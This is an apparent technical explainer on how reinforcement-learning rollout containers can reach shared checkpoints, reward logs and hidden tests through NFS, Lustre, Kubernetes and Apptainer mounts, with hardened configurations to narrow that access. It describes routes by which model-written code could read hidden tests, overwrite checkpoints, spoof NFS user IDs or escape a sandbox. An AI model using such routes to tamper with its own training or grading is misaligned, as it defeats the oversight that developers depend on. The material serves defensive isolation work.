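# Shared storage mounts in reinforcement learning: how rollout containers reach checkpoints, reward logs and datasets

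## The training loop, its storage and the rollout container

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to teach language models to work with tools, for instance to edit a software project's files, run commands and read the output. The commands are real programs that run in containers, which are isolated environments on the machines of a computing cluster. The same cluster stores the model's saved weights, the scores, the tasks and their answers. Teams often keep these files on storage that every machine can reach. If they also attach that storage to the containers, code that the model writes may be able to read or change the files that determine what the model learns.

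### From a task to new weights

Harbor, a framework for evaluating and training models in containers, defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script. For example, the instruction might ask the model to repair a bug, while the container holds the faulty program and the software needed to run it, and the test script checks the repair. A rollout is one attempt at the task, including all its commands and their results.

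*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that runs each rollout in three stages. It first creates the container and gives the model a set of tools. The model then writes text that includes a command, a program called the rollout controller sends the command into the container, and the output returns to the model, which uses it to produce its next step. A rollout commonly takes dozens of these turns. Finally, a grader scores the result against the known correct outcome and returns one number, the reward. The recorded sequence of model outputs, commands and results is called the trajectory.

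An inference server, a program on GPU machines, runs the model to generate text, and the rollout container executes only the commands. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, explains in its guide to sandboxes, another word for such containers, that code from a model is untrusted and, without isolation, could modify the host machine's files or reach the network. Some teams instead use a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, as Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon. The term rollout container can cover both, since a virtual machine can also mount shared storage.

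The trainer, the group of processes that computes new weights, needs many rollouts at a time. In the reasoning stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts for every training step, 4,096 in all. Methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) judge each attempt against the other attempts at the same task, and a larger group makes the comparison less noisy. In the usual form of GRPO an attempt's advantage is

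A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, m the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. Suppose that one of four attempts passes its tests and earns 1, while the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempt's text more likely and the failures' text less likely. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

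The inference server then loads the new weights and the next batch begins. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the trainer receives trajectories and rewards over HTTP and never touches the container's files. The loop can therefore run without a directory shared by the trainer and the container. The reasons for sharing directories are practical and have much to do with the files a run keeps.

### What the loop stores

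A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, often with the other data that the trainer needs to resume after an interruption. CoreWeave's tutorial *Run veRL on SUNK* uses verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, to train an eight-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight GPUs. Each of the eight trainer processes saves three files, one each for its part of the weights, its part of the optimizer state (the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight), and extra state. According to verl's *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training*, the saved data can include the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generators, and a small text file beside the checkpoints records the latest saved iteration. The tutorial's checkpoints are .pt files, which PyTorch writes in Python's pickle format by default, and loading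 a pickle file can execute code.

AReaL, another open-source training system, saves two kinds of checkpoint. One contains only the weights, for use in other software. The other is for recovery and contains the weights, optimizer state and random-number state. Each new recovery checkpoint overwrites the last to save disk space, so a team that relies on these alone can return only to the most recent one. The trainer writes both kinds and reads the recovery checkpoint when it restarts. An inference server that loads its weights from storage needs only read access.

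Trajectories and scores accumulate much faster than checkpoints, because every rollout produces some. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, the documentation of a commercial training service, lists the files one run writes: metrics for each training iteration, the configuration, checkpoint records, and both readable reports and machine-readable summaries of the rollouts. All of these go to one location, which may be a local path or a cloud storage bucket. The stored scores and any accompanying grader output form the reward log. The rollout controller must write trajectories, the grader must write scores, and the trainer must read both. The configuration holds settings such as the model and dataset. The trainer reads it at the start, and nothing in the loop needs to change it afterwards.

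Datasets supply the tasks. CoreWeave's tutorial downloads GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and saves the training and test portions as two files in the same directory, using the first for training and the second for validation. The program that hands out tasks needs to read the dataset, but a rollout container needs at most the input files for its own task.

Hidden tests and reference answers need more care, because a model that can read them can pass without doing the work. The grader must read them, but where it runs the tests varies. Chang and colleagues run a task's tests in the same sandbox the model worked in, so the tests have to be made available there at some point. Harbor also offers a mode with a separate environment for verification. In either setup, the model's commands don't need access to the tests during the attempt.

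### Containers, mounts, shared filesystems and buckets

A container is a group of processes that share the host machine's operating-system kernel but have their own view of files, processes and network. Its files come from an image, a packaged copy of an operating system's files with the programs and libraries for the task. Changes to these files usually go to a temporary layer on top of the image. This layer disappears with the container, so a new rollout can begin from the same state as the last one did.

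Linux presents all files as one directory tree, and a mount attaches another filesystem or directory at a path in that tree. Programs open files below that path with the same calls they use for any other file. A bind mount makes an existing host directory appear at a second path, which can be inside a container. Files that a process writes below a mount go to the storage behind it and remain after the container is gone. An administrator can also make a mount read-only, so the kernel rejects attempts to write through it.

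The storage behind the mount may be on another machine. A shared filesystem, such as NFS or Lustre, lets many machines use one directory tree held on file servers. An object store keeps whole objects under names in a collection called a bucket, and programs fetch or replace them by sending requests over the network with a credential. It has no true directories, although names with slashes look like paths. A bucket mount is software that presents a bucket as a directory and turns file operations into storage requests, so ordinary programs can use it.

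The word namespace needs care here, because engineers use it for three separate things:

- A mount namespace is a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a group of processes its own set of mounts. Each container normally has one.
- A Kubernetes namespace groups the objects that administrators create in Kubernetes, a system that schedules containers across a cluster. One such object is the pod, a set of containers that Kubernetes starts together.
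- Storage engineers also call a filesystem's directory tree its namespace.

Separate namespaces do not guarantee that rollouts are isolated. Two pods can be in different Kubernetes namespaces, and their containers can have separate mount namespaces, yet both containers can mount the same NFS directory and share its files.

### Why teams mount shared storage in rollout containers

Copying a large dataset into thousands of short-lived containers takes time and disk space. The *Volumes* documentation from Daytona, a sandbox provider, describes mounting a bucket instead. Sandboxes can then read large files immediately, without a separate upload to each one. Daytona suggests this method for datasets, model weights and build caches. Microsoft Azure's *Volumes* recommends Azure's own object storage for large datasets that many sandboxes read.

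Shared storage also helps containers start quickly. Zhang and colleagues package each container image as a single file, which they consider well suited to the shared filesystems of research clusters. DeepSeek's sandbox platform reads image data from a shared filesystem only when a sandbox needs it, as Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. Shared storage can also replace downloads at startup. Verl-SWE-RL's *Rewards & Throughput*, the operating notes of one training set-up, describes a run in which every reward was zero, although the model's own tests appeared to pass. The grading script depended on a code repository that each container tried to download when it started, but the containers had no internet access and the failed download produced only a warning. All advantages were therefore zero, and the model learned nothing. The recommended fix is to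 place one copy of the repository, about 53 megabytes, on shared storage and mount it read-only in every pod.

Results also have to get out of the container. According to Harbor's *Artifact Collection*, a Docker container has one output directory mounted from the host, so the files in it need no download. For remote sandboxes, Harbor downloads the files after the attempt. On its product page *Sandboxes for parallel RL rollouts*, the cloud provider Beam advises customers to start thousands of sandboxes, let them write to a shared volume, and mount the same volume in the function that updates the model. The sample code reads trajectories from that volume and saves the new policy checkpoint to it. Unless the team restricts what each sandbox mounts, a sandbox that writes its output there can also reach the checkpoint. The page is a vendor's short example and does not show how many customers build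 their systems this way.

The last attraction of a shared mount is that the same path works everywhere. CoreWeave's tutorial requires NFS for data, checkpoints and container images, and its script exits with an error if any of five directories is on another type of filesystem. The script then mounts the data and checkpoint directories in the training containers under the same paths they have outside. WebGym's *Multi-Node Mode* covers a system that spreads rollouts and training over several machines, and it requires a shared filesystem at the same path on all of them. verl-omni's *Multi-Node Training* requires shared access to weights, data and a writable checkpoint directory. These requirements apply to the machines and containers that run the training software, and they do not show that anyone mounts the same directories where the model's commands run. They do explain why the directories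 are already present on machines that may also host rollout containers, where one more line of configuration would mount them in those containers.

None of these purposes requires a rollout container to write to checkpoints or to read hidden tests. Harbor mounts one output directory, and the fix in the Verl-SWE-RL notes mounts one repository read-only. Daytona lets a customer restrict a sandbox to a single folder of a volume, and recommends this for data that belongs to separate users. Mounting the whole volume is easier, however, because the command-line option supports only that, and restricting the mount to a folder requires an API call.

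### A hypothetical cluster

A hypothetical cluster makes the consequences easier to follow. It describes no real company's system. Its engineers keep everything for one training run in a single tree on shared storage:

```
/shared/run42/
    ckpt/      checkpoints, optimizer state, run configuration
    rewards/   reward log and trajectories
    data/      task prompts and input files
    tests/     hidden tests and reference answers
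    scratch/   working files, one directory per rollout
```

The engineers wanted rollout containers to read inputs from `data` and write results to `scratch`. They mounted the whole parent directory, `/shared/run42`, read-write in every rollout container, as they had already done on the machines that run the other components. They chose this because one mount covered both directories and a path in a log file would refer to the same location on every machine.

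Suppose the model's task is to repair a program that misreads dates. The rollout controller picks the task from `data`, creates a directory for the attempt in `scratch` and starts a container. The model's commands edit and run the program there. When the model stops, the grader copies that task's tests from `tests` into the container, runs them, and writes the score to `rewards`, where the controller has already put the trajectory. The trainer reads the scores and trajectories of the whole group, computes new weights and saves them in `ckpt`. The inference server loads them from there.

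The middle column of the table shows the access each component needs for its part in the sequence. Every component has more than it needs, but model-written code can directly use only the rollout container's excess access. The container runs the model's code twice, once during the attempt and again during the tests, while the other components run only the team's own software.

| Component | Access it needs | Access it has |
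|---|---|---|
| Rollout container | `data`: read its own task's files<br>`scratch`: read and write its own directory<br>`ckpt`, `rewards`, `tests`: none | Read and write, whole tree |
| Rollout controller | `data`: read<br>`scratch`: create and remove directories<br>`rewards`: write trajectories<br>`ckpt`, `tests`: none | Read and write, whole tree |
| Grader | `tests`: read<br>`rewards`: write scores<br>`ckpt`, `data`, `scratch`: none | Read and write, whole tree |
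| Trainer | `ckpt`: read and write<br>`rewards`: read<br>`data`, `tests`, `scratch`: none | Read and write, whole tree |
| Inference server | `ckpt`: read<br>`rewards`, `data`, `tests`, `scratch`: none | Read and write, whole tree |

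## How a storage mount enters a container

On the hypothetical cluster, model-written code gets access to storage in three steps. The host machine mounts the file server's storage, the container runtime binds a directory from that storage into the container, and the kernel checks the identity of each process that opens a file. The engineers could have limited access at any of these steps.

### From the file server to an open file

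The host, which Kubernetes calls a node, mounts the NFS directory at `/shared`, usually when it boots. Its kernel then keeps the connection to the file server and turns file operations under `/shared` into network requests.

Docker and Kubernetes start a container with a program called a container runtime, commonly runc. The runtime creates a process in a new mount namespace, which begins as a copy of the host's mounts. It attaches the container's image, bind-mounts the host directories listed in the configuration to paths inside the image's tree, makes that tree the process's root directory and detaches the host's old tree. The model's first command runs after these steps, so it can open a host file only through one of the bind mounts. A bind mount gives access to the original files, not copies, so if a command in the container overwrites `/shared/run42/ckpt/step_400.pt`, the trainer gets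 the new contents the next time it opens the file.

When a process opens a file, the kernel compares the process's numeric user ID (UID) and group IDs (GIDs) with those of the file. Nine mode bits determine whether the owner, members of the file's group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. Suppose the trainer runs as UID 2001, and the checkpoint belongs to that user and to group 3000, with mode 640. The trainer may read and write the file, other users in group 3000 may only read it, and everyone else has no access. Each directory on the path also has its own permissions, and a process that may write to a directory can usually delete or replace the files in it, even files it may not write to. An NFS server makes its own permission check, and it may treat the host's root user as an unprivileged user, a setting known as root squash.

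Blocking a container's network keeps model-written code from contacting a server directly, but the code can still use a mounted directory because the host's kernel communicates with the file server. Zhang and colleagues can start their rollout containers without external network access. *Sandman* (2026), by Yan, Wang and colleagues, describes Amazon's sandbox service for reinforcement learning, whose firewall rules block all outgoing traffic except loopback connections and replies.

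### Docker and Kubernetes

Docker's *Access a local folder from a container* explains that a container can't access host directories unless someone mounts them with the `--mount` or `--volume` option. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, the container can write to a mounted directory unless the option includes `readonly`, and the mount includes any filesystems mounted below that directory. Moving the checkpoints to a separate filesystem therefore doesn't keep them out of the container if the host mounts that filesystem at `/shared/run42/ckpt` and the container gets `/shared/run42`. The setting `bind-recursive=disabled` excludes nested mounts. The command `docker inspect` lists a container's mounts, with the source of each and whether the container can write to it.

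A Kubernetes pod's `volumes` field lists the storage available to the pod, and each container's `volumeMounts` field sets the paths where that container mounts it, so two containers in one pod can have different storage. A `hostPath` volume makes a directory on the node available to the pod. If the node already mounts `/shared`, a few lines of configuration give a pod access to the run's files.

Kubernetes' documentation for version 1.35 advises users to avoid `hostPath` where possible. Even a read-only mount can expose the node's credentials or the socket used to control the container runtime, and either may allow an escape from the container. According to a Kubernetes book from Manning, files that one pod leaves in the directory are also available to later pods on the same node, so one rollout could leave files for the next.

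Administrators can forbid `hostPath` with an admission policy, a rule that Kubernetes applies to each pod before creating it. *Volume Security Policy*, documentation from the software vendor Alauda, gives a rule for the policy program Kyverno that rejects every pod setting `spec.volumes[*].hostPath`. OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's OpenShift, requires pods to be privileged to use `hostPath` and recommends `hostPath` mainly for testing and development.

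Even with these restrictions, a pod can reach the same files in other ways. Kubernetes' *Volumes* describes `nfs` as a separate volume type, for which the pod specifies the server and directory. A pod can also mount shared storage through a PersistentVolume, an object that represents a piece of storage in the cluster. To do so, it names a PersistentVolumeClaim, a request that Kubernetes has matched to the volume. Each claim matches one volume, but many pods on different nodes can use the same claim if its access mode is ReadWriteMany. To block these routes, the team removes the `nfs` entry or the claim from the rollout pod's `volumes` and uses admission policies to stop anyone from adding it back.

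By default, Kubernetes also mounts a token that lets the pod call the Kubernetes API. The token matters for storage if its account is allowed to create pods, because a new pod can specify volumes that the original pod lacks. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` stops Kubernetes from mounting the token, and the pods of Yan and colleagues don't have one.

### Slurm and Apptainer

Research clusters often use Slurm, a scheduler that runs jobs under the account of the user who submitted them. Container plugins such as NVIDIA's Pyxis add mount options to Slurm's commands. In Pyxis, `--container-mounts` lists the directories to bind, and `--no-container-mount-home` keeps the user's home directory out of the container. Administrators can configure further mounts in Enroot, the runtime beneath Pyxis, so a job's command line may not show all of its container's mounts.

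Apptainer, formerly called Singularity, binds several directories into a container by default. Apptainer's *Bind Paths and Mounts* lists the user's home directory, the current working directory, `/tmp`, `/var/tmp` and system paths such as `/proc`. Sylabs' *Bind Paths and Mounts*, which documents a separately developed version of Singularity, has the same list. These defaults suit scientists who run their own analyses. Sigma2's *Filesystem Mounts in Apptainer*, a guide from Norway's national supercomputing service, explains that users keep their identity and permissions inside the container and can read and write the cluster's shared storage there.

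The same defaults suit rollouts poorly because they give model-written code the permissions of whoever started the job and access to that person's home directory, where people often keep SSH keys and cloud credentials. Zhang and colleagues, for example, run their reinforcement learning rollouts in Singularity containers on Slurm clusters. If the rollout controller on the hypothetical cluster started its containers from `/shared/run42`, Apptainer would bind the whole run directory as the working directory, even though no option named it.

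Turning the defaults off takes several settings. The option `--no-home` removes the home directory but keeps the working directory, which may lie inside it, so Apptainer recommends `--no-mount home,cwd` for users who want neither. With `--containall`, the container gets temporary directories in memory in place of `/tmp`, `/var/tmp` and the home directory. An administrator may have added bind paths, or set `mount hostfs = yes`, which binds every filesystem on the host. The next command excludes these too:

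```
apptainer exec --containall \
  --no-mount home,cwd,bind-paths,hostfs task.sif <command>
```

The launcher should also clear the environment variables `APPTAINER_BIND`, `APPTAINER_BINDPATH` and `APPTAINER_MOUNT`. Each can add binds that don't appear on the command line, and a user may have set one long ago in a shell startup file.

Some training systems use the kernel's isolation features without a container runtime. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each rollout its own mount namespace and uses `chroot`, which changes a process's root directory. It then binds system directories, including `/root` and `/mnt`, and a shared Python installation into each sandbox. The paper's experiments ran on a single machine, but on a cluster that attaches shared storage below `/mnt`, binding `/mnt` along with its nested mounts would make that storage accessible in every sandbox,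 despite the separate namespaces.

### What root in the container means outside it

Model-written code often runs as root, since many tasks involve installing packages. A user namespace is a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own set of user IDs. Without one, root in the container is also UID 0 on the host. Yan and colleagues run production rollouts as root in runc containers without user namespaces. Root in a container can normally override a file's mode bits, so they offer little protection on a local disk.

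With a user namespace, the runtime maps the container's IDs to unprivileged IDs on the host, for example 0 to 100000 and 1000 to 101000. If a bug lets a root process escape the container, it has UID 100000 on the host, where it should own nothing of value. The process also has UID 100000 when it accesses files through an ordinary bind mount, so the container can't use files that belong to UID 0 or 1000 on the disk. Kubernetes once had to change the owner of every file in a volume to solve this, which made pods with large volumes slow to start.

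ID-mapped mounts, which Linux introduced in version 5.12, translate file ownership IDs at the mount and leave ownership on the disk unchanged. They helped user namespaces become a stable Kubernetes feature in version 1.36 (Kubernetes, 2026). Setting `hostUsers: false` gives a pod its own user namespace. Files that belong to UID 0 on the disk then appear to belong to root in the container. The translation also restores root's power over other users' files in the volume if the IDs of those files are within the mapped range. User namespaces therefore protect the node much better than they protect the pod's volumes.

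User namespaces also depend on the type of storage. According to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, every filesystem in the pod's volumes must support ID-mapped mounts. Common local filesystems such as ext4 and XFS do, but NFS was the notable exception as of April 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025). A team that mounts NFS in its rollout pods may have to run those pods without user namespaces, and so also lose the protection that user namespaces give the node.

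Apptainer normally keeps the UID of the user who started the container. The option `--fakeroot` makes this user appear as root inside the container, but the process still has the user's ordinary permissions outside it. Zhang and colleagues use this option so that rollouts can install packages. The table applies these rules to the checkpoint with owner 2001, group 3000 and mode 640.

| How the container runs | Identity of its root user at the mounted directory | Access to the checkpoint |
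|---|---|---|
| Docker or Kubernetes without a user namespace | UID 0 | Read and write on a local disk; on NFS the server decides |
| User namespace, ordinary bind mount | Unprivileged, for example UID 100000 | None |
| Kubernetes user namespace, ID-mapped mount | UID 0 | Read and write |
| Apptainer with `--fakeroot`, started by the trainer's user | UID 2001 | Read and write |

Group settings can give a process that does not run as root access to the same file. The pod setting `fsGroup` adds a group ID to the container's processes. On volume types that support it, Kubernetes also assigns the files to that group and gives the group read and write permission. It generally doesn't change the files on `hostPath` and NFS volumes, but the processes still receive the group ID. If engineers set `fsGroup: 3000` so that rollouts can write to `scratch`, and the checkpoint directory is also mounted,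 every rollout can read the checkpoint because its mode lets group 3000 read it. Using a separate group for `scratch` avoids this.

### Stronger sandboxes, shared directories and disks

runc containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug may let a process escape its container. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Firecracker and Kata Containers run code in microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels. Both approaches leave model-written code fewer ways to attack the host's kernel.

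gVisor and Kata both still expose any directory that the configuration passes through. gVisor receives the program's file request, and its own components carry out the operation on the host's file. Kata can share a host directory through virtio-fs, in which a program on the host performs file operations for the virtual machine. If the engineers pass `/shared/run42` through with write access, runc, gVisor and Kata all allow the container to overwrite a checkpoint there. A stronger sandbox is still worth having because it protects everything the engineers did not pass through.

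Yan and colleagues kept runc because microVMs would have needed physical machines or nested virtualization, and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter behind their outbound rules. They claim no protection against a malicious tenant on the same node. In their design, the small program that receives commands for a sandbox enters the task's image through a read-only mount, which is a good example of keeping a mount narrow.

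That program could also be used to reach files without a shared mount. Earlier deployments did not authenticate requests to it, and in a live check an unrelated pod ran commands in other sandboxes. Such commands can use anything the target container mounts, so in a grading container they could reach the hidden tests. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox.

A team can attach a block device instead of a directory. A block device is a real or virtual disk that stores numbered blocks, and the machine that mounts it manages the filesystem. Many pods can write to an NFS volume at once, but an iSCSI volume, a disk reached over the network, can have many readers but only one writer, according to Kubernetes' documentation for version 1.35. Apptainer can also mount a directory from an image file. It allows a writable ext3 image in only one container at a time, and SquashFS images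 are always read-only.

A disk is useful for rollouts because it holds only the files someone has copied to it. A new disk with one task's inputs gives the container no access to the checkpoints, and a later change on the file server can't make them appear there. Copying the files takes time and disk space. After a rollout has written to a disk, a host that mounts it must interpret filesystem structures that model-written code may have altered, so it is safer to read the disk inside another sandbox.

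### Mounts on the node

A container's list of mounts shows which storage model-written code can reach as files while the isolation holds. Code that escapes can also reach the node's mounts, with whatever UID it has there. Every node of the hypothetical cluster mounts `/shared`, so even code in a rollout container without any mounts could reach the checkpoints by exploiting a serious kernel bug. Code in a privileged container, or with access to the runtime's socket, can escape to the node without a kernel bug.

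A node's mounts also depend on which pods run there. Kubernetes mounts a pod's volumes on the node, usually below `/var/lib/kubelet/pods`, before the runtime binds them into the containers. If a trainer pod starts on a node that hosts rollouts, that node also mounts the trainer's checkpoint volume. The `subPath` setting binds only one folder of a volume into a container, but the node still mounts the whole volume.

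Yan and colleagues report that one large production system ran 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, on nodes where they shared a kernel with other pods. How much a sandbox escape would expose on such a node depends on what the other pods mount.

By default, storage that an administrator mounts on a node after a container starts does not appear in that container. If a pod binds `/mnt` with the Kubernetes setting `mountPropagation: HostToContainer`, training storage that an administrator later attaches below `/mnt` does appear in the running container. Rollout containers do not need this setting, and omitting it keeps the default, `None`.

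### One task's folder instead of the whole run

Suppose the file server exports the run under the same path that the nodes use. The relevant part of the engineers' original pod specification would then be:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
    - name: rollout
      image: registry.example/date-repair:1
      volumeMounts:
        - name: run
          mountPath: /shared/run42
  volumes:
    - name: run
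      nfs:
        server: files.example
        path: /shared/run42
```

The single path exposes `ckpt`, `rewards`, `data`, `tests` and `scratch`, including the inputs of every other task and the working files of every other rollout. The corrected specification mounts only this task's folder in `data` and this rollout's folder in `scratch`:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: rollout-88213
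spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  nodeSelector:
    pool: rollouts
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 20001
    runAsGroup: 20001
  containers:
    - name: rollout
      image: registry.example/date-repair:1
      volumeMounts:
        - name: task
          mountPath: /task
          readOnly: true
        - name: work
          mountPath: /work
  volumes:
    - name: task
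      nfs:
        server: files.example
        path: /shared/run42/data/task-0917
        readOnly: true
    - name: work
      nfs:
        server: files.example
        path: /shared/run42/scratch/rollout-88213
```

The rollout controller assigns the `scratch` folder to UID 20001 before the pod starts. Both volumes point directly to their folders instead of using `subPath`, so the node does not mount the rest of the run for this pod. The `nodeSelector` line places the pod on nodes reserved for rollouts. The engineers must remove the general `/shared` mount from those nodes and keep trainer pods off them. Tasks that need root cannot use the three user settings, so the choice of folders matters even more for them.

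Inside the container, the parent of `/work` is the container's root directory, so a command can't move up from there to the other folders in `scratch`. A symbolic link in the task's folder that points to `/shared/run42/ckpt` is broken, because the container has no such path. But a hard link still works, because it is a second name for the same file. If a tool that saves disk space has hard-linked a reference answer into the task's folder, the rollout can read it there.

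The folder should belong to one rollout, even if several agents take part. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train groups of up to nine agents that work on a task together and deliberately share a filesystem. Such a group needs a common `/work`, but not other groups' folders.

The engineers lose the convenience that led them to mount the parent directory, since `/work/output.txt` is now a different file in each rollout. The rollout controller can record which `scratch` folder belongs to which pod. The new specification does not change the file server's settings, so if the server still shares all of `/shared/run42` with the rollout nodes, a process that gains root on one of them may be able to mount the rest of that directory.

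## How NFS and Lustre decide whom to trust

To stop a process with root access on a rollout node from reaching the rest of the run, the file server needs its own rules for which machines may connect, how to identify the user behind each request, and what that user may do.

### User numbers that the client reports

An NFS client reads, writes and performs other file operations by sending the server remote procedure calls (RPCs). In AUTH_SYS, a common authentication mode, each call contains a user ID, a primary group ID and up to 16 further group IDs. The server compares these numbers with the file's owner, group and mode bits. Myklebust and Lever point out in the internet standard RFC 9289, *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, that no authority signs or verifies the numbers. Each call also contains a name for the client machine, but servers typically ignore it.

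AUTH_SYS works well enough when the same administrators control the server and every client. The client's kernel fills in the user and group IDs, so an ordinary user can't impersonate another user. Root on the client can, because root may start a process under any user ID, and a program that composes its own NFS calls can put any ID in them. According to Oracle's *NFS Authentication and Encryption Options* (2017), anyone with root access on a client can easily defeat this mode.

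By default, the Linux NFS server accepts AUTH_SYS calls only from network ports below 1024, which Unix systems traditionally reserve for root. This is a small safeguard against programs without root, but it doesn't stop a process that has root.

Suppose the hypothetical cluster's file server has this line in `/etc/exports`, the file that lists which directories it offers to which machines:

```
/shared  10.20.0.0/16(rw)
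```

The line gives every machine whose address begins with 10.20 read and write access to the whole tree. By default, according to *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for this file, the server uses AUTH_SYS, maps requests from root to an anonymous user and accepts connections without encryption.

### Root squash, squashing everyone and read-only exports

By default, the server applies root squash: it replaces user ID 0 and group ID 0 with those of an unprivileged account, normally 65534, and leaves all other IDs alone. Root on a client therefore doesn't have root access to every file on the server. Administrators can turn this off with `no_root_squash`, which the manual describes as useful mainly for diskless clients.

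If a rollout container runs as root without a user namespace and tries to open the trainer's checkpoint, which has owner 2001 and mode 640, root squash makes the server treat the request as coming from user 65534 and refuse it. But root in the container can normally start a process as user 2001. The node's kernel correctly reports 2001, and the server lets the process read and change the checkpoint. Root squash protects files that only root may use, but a training run's files usually belong to ordinary accounts.

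With `all_squash`, the server replaces every user and group ID with those of the unprivileged account or another account the administrator chooses. A process then gains nothing by choosing the trainer's ID, though it can still use any file whose mode bits allow access to everyone. All rollouts share one identity on the server, so file ownership can't keep one rollout out of another's `scratch` folder. That separation depends on each container's mounts.

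Exporting a filesystem with the `ro` option makes the server refuse every request to change it, whichever user sends the request. This is stronger than a read-only mount in the pod specification because it also applies to root on the node. It doesn't restrict reading, so a client can still read hidden tests if their permissions allow it or if the client can choose a user ID that has access.

The server can apply different options to different machines, for example `rw` for training nodes and `ro` for rollout nodes. A rule for a single host overrides a rule for its network, even if the network's rule comes first on the line. A forgotten `rw` entry for one rollout node would leave that node with `rw` when the rest of its network is set to `ro`.

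### Kerberos and TLS

With Kerberos, the file server requires cryptographic proof of a user's identity instead of trusting the client's statement. A central service checks the user's password or stored key and issues a ticket, which the NFS client uses to prove the user's identity to the server. Changing a process's user ID to 2001 does not by itself give it the trainer's ticket. The export option `sec=krb5` requires this authentication, `krb5i` also detects changes to calls in transit, and `krb5p` adds encryption of their contents.

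The protection depends on where the tickets are. If a trainer runs on the same node as the rollouts, a process that gains root there can usually use or copy the trainer's ticket. Engineers might also put a powerful account's credentials in the rollout container so that its commands can reach the storage. In both cases Kerberos accepts the credentials because they are valid, even though model-written code should not have had access to them. The administrator must also leave `sys` (the option's name for AUTH_SYS) out of the list of permitted modes, or clients can still use it.

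TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, can also protect NFS traffic. If only the server has a certificate, the client can verify the server's identity, but the server can't verify the client's. In mutual TLS, both machines present certificates or another trusted key. Myklebust and Lever recommend mutual TLS for sites that keep AUTH_SYS, because the server can then use the client machine's verified identity to decide whether to accept the user numbers it sends.

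Neither mode authenticates the user. Many users on one machine may share the same connection, and the certificate doesn't identify which of them made a request. A rollout node with a valid certificate can still send requests as user 2001. Mutual TLS is therefore most useful for keeping unknown machines out and for stopping one machine from posing as another. Root on a node may also be able to read the node's TLS key and use its identity elsewhere.

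Even with TLS installed, a Linux NFS server by default accepts connections without encryption, with encryption alone or with mutual authentication (`xprtsec=none:tls:mtls`). To exclude machines without certificates, an administrator must set `xprtsec=mtls` on the export.

### Exporting part of a filesystem

On NFS, exporting only `/shared/run42/data` to the rollout nodes protects the run less than it appears to if `data` and `ckpt` are directories of the same filesystem.

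An NFS client looks up a file by name and receives a filehandle, a short identifier that it uses in later calls instead of the path. When a call arrives, the server can easily check that the handle belongs to an exported filesystem. Checking that the file lies below the exported directory takes more work, and Linux servers skip that check by default. Arch Linux's copy of the exports manual warns that a malicious user may reach files outside the exported directory by guessing their handles. In some cases, the user may reach another filesystem by replacing the exported directory with a symbolic link. FreeBSD's manual likewise states that exporting a directory does not guarantee that clients can reach only the files below it. According to NetBSD's *exports(5)*, a client that has mounted one subdirectory can still reach the whole filesystem through individual RPCs.

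Code that can only use an existing mount can't normally send the server a guessed file handle, because the node's kernel builds the NFS calls. The risk comes from a process that has root on the node or can contact the server directly. File permissions still apply to a guessed handle, but under AUTH_SYS such a process can also choose its user ID.

The manual's remedy is `subtree_check`, which makes the server check the file's location. A 2024 copy of the manual names the opposite option, `no_subtree_check`, in its warning about subdirectories, but its description of the two options shows that this is a mistake. The check can cause errors when someone renames a file that a client has open. Training software that writes a checkpoint under a temporary name and then renames it could encounter these errors.

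A newer defence is to make handles hard to forge. *NFSD changes for the v7.1 merge window* (Lever, 2026) describes a Linux 7.1 option, `sign_fh`. With it, the server attaches a short code to each handle, computed with a secret key, and rejects any handle whose code is wrong. The option is off by default. Turning it on or changing the key invalidates the handles clients already hold, so administrators need to plan for clients to remount.

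Putting the data on a separate filesystem avoids the problem of guessed handles, since the server can easily tell filesystems apart. This helps only if the server doesn't also export that filesystem. If an export has the `crossmnt` option, clients can use every filesystem mounted below it on the server. A rollout node with access to the parent export would then still be able to reach `ckpt` after it was moved to its own disk and mounted at the old path.

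### Lustre's nodemaps and filesets

Lustre spreads a filesystem's files over many servers and is common on large research clusters. Its clients also report user IDs. According to the Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security*, root on any client can read, change or delete every file unless the site has set up root squash.

Lustre administrators control which clients to trust with nodemaps, each of which is a set of rules for a group of client machines. Lustre identifies a machine by its network identifier (NID), such as `10.20.8.14@tcp`. When a client mounts the filesystem, the server applies the nodemap whose ranges include the client's NID, or the default nodemap if none do. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) describes the two main properties. With `admin=1`, root on the client remains root on the filesystem, and with `trusted=1`, other users keep their IDs. A nodemap with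 only `trusted=1` works like NFS root squash and has the same weakness. When both properties are 0, the server squashes every ID that the administrator has not explicitly mapped, much as `all_squash` does.

Lustre 2.17 added a better option for rollouts, an offset that the server adds to every user ID from a nodemap's clients. A fileset then limits those clients to one directory of the filesystem. If `/shared` were a Lustre filesystem, the engineers could combine the two for their rollout nodes:

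```
lctl nodemap_add rollouts
lctl nodemap_add_range --name rollouts --range 10.20.8.[1-200]@tcp
lctl nodemap_modify --name rollouts --property trusted=1
lctl nodemap_add_offset --name rollouts --offset 100000 --limit 50000
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name rollouts --fileset /run42/scratch
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name rollouts --fileset /run42/data --alt --ro
```

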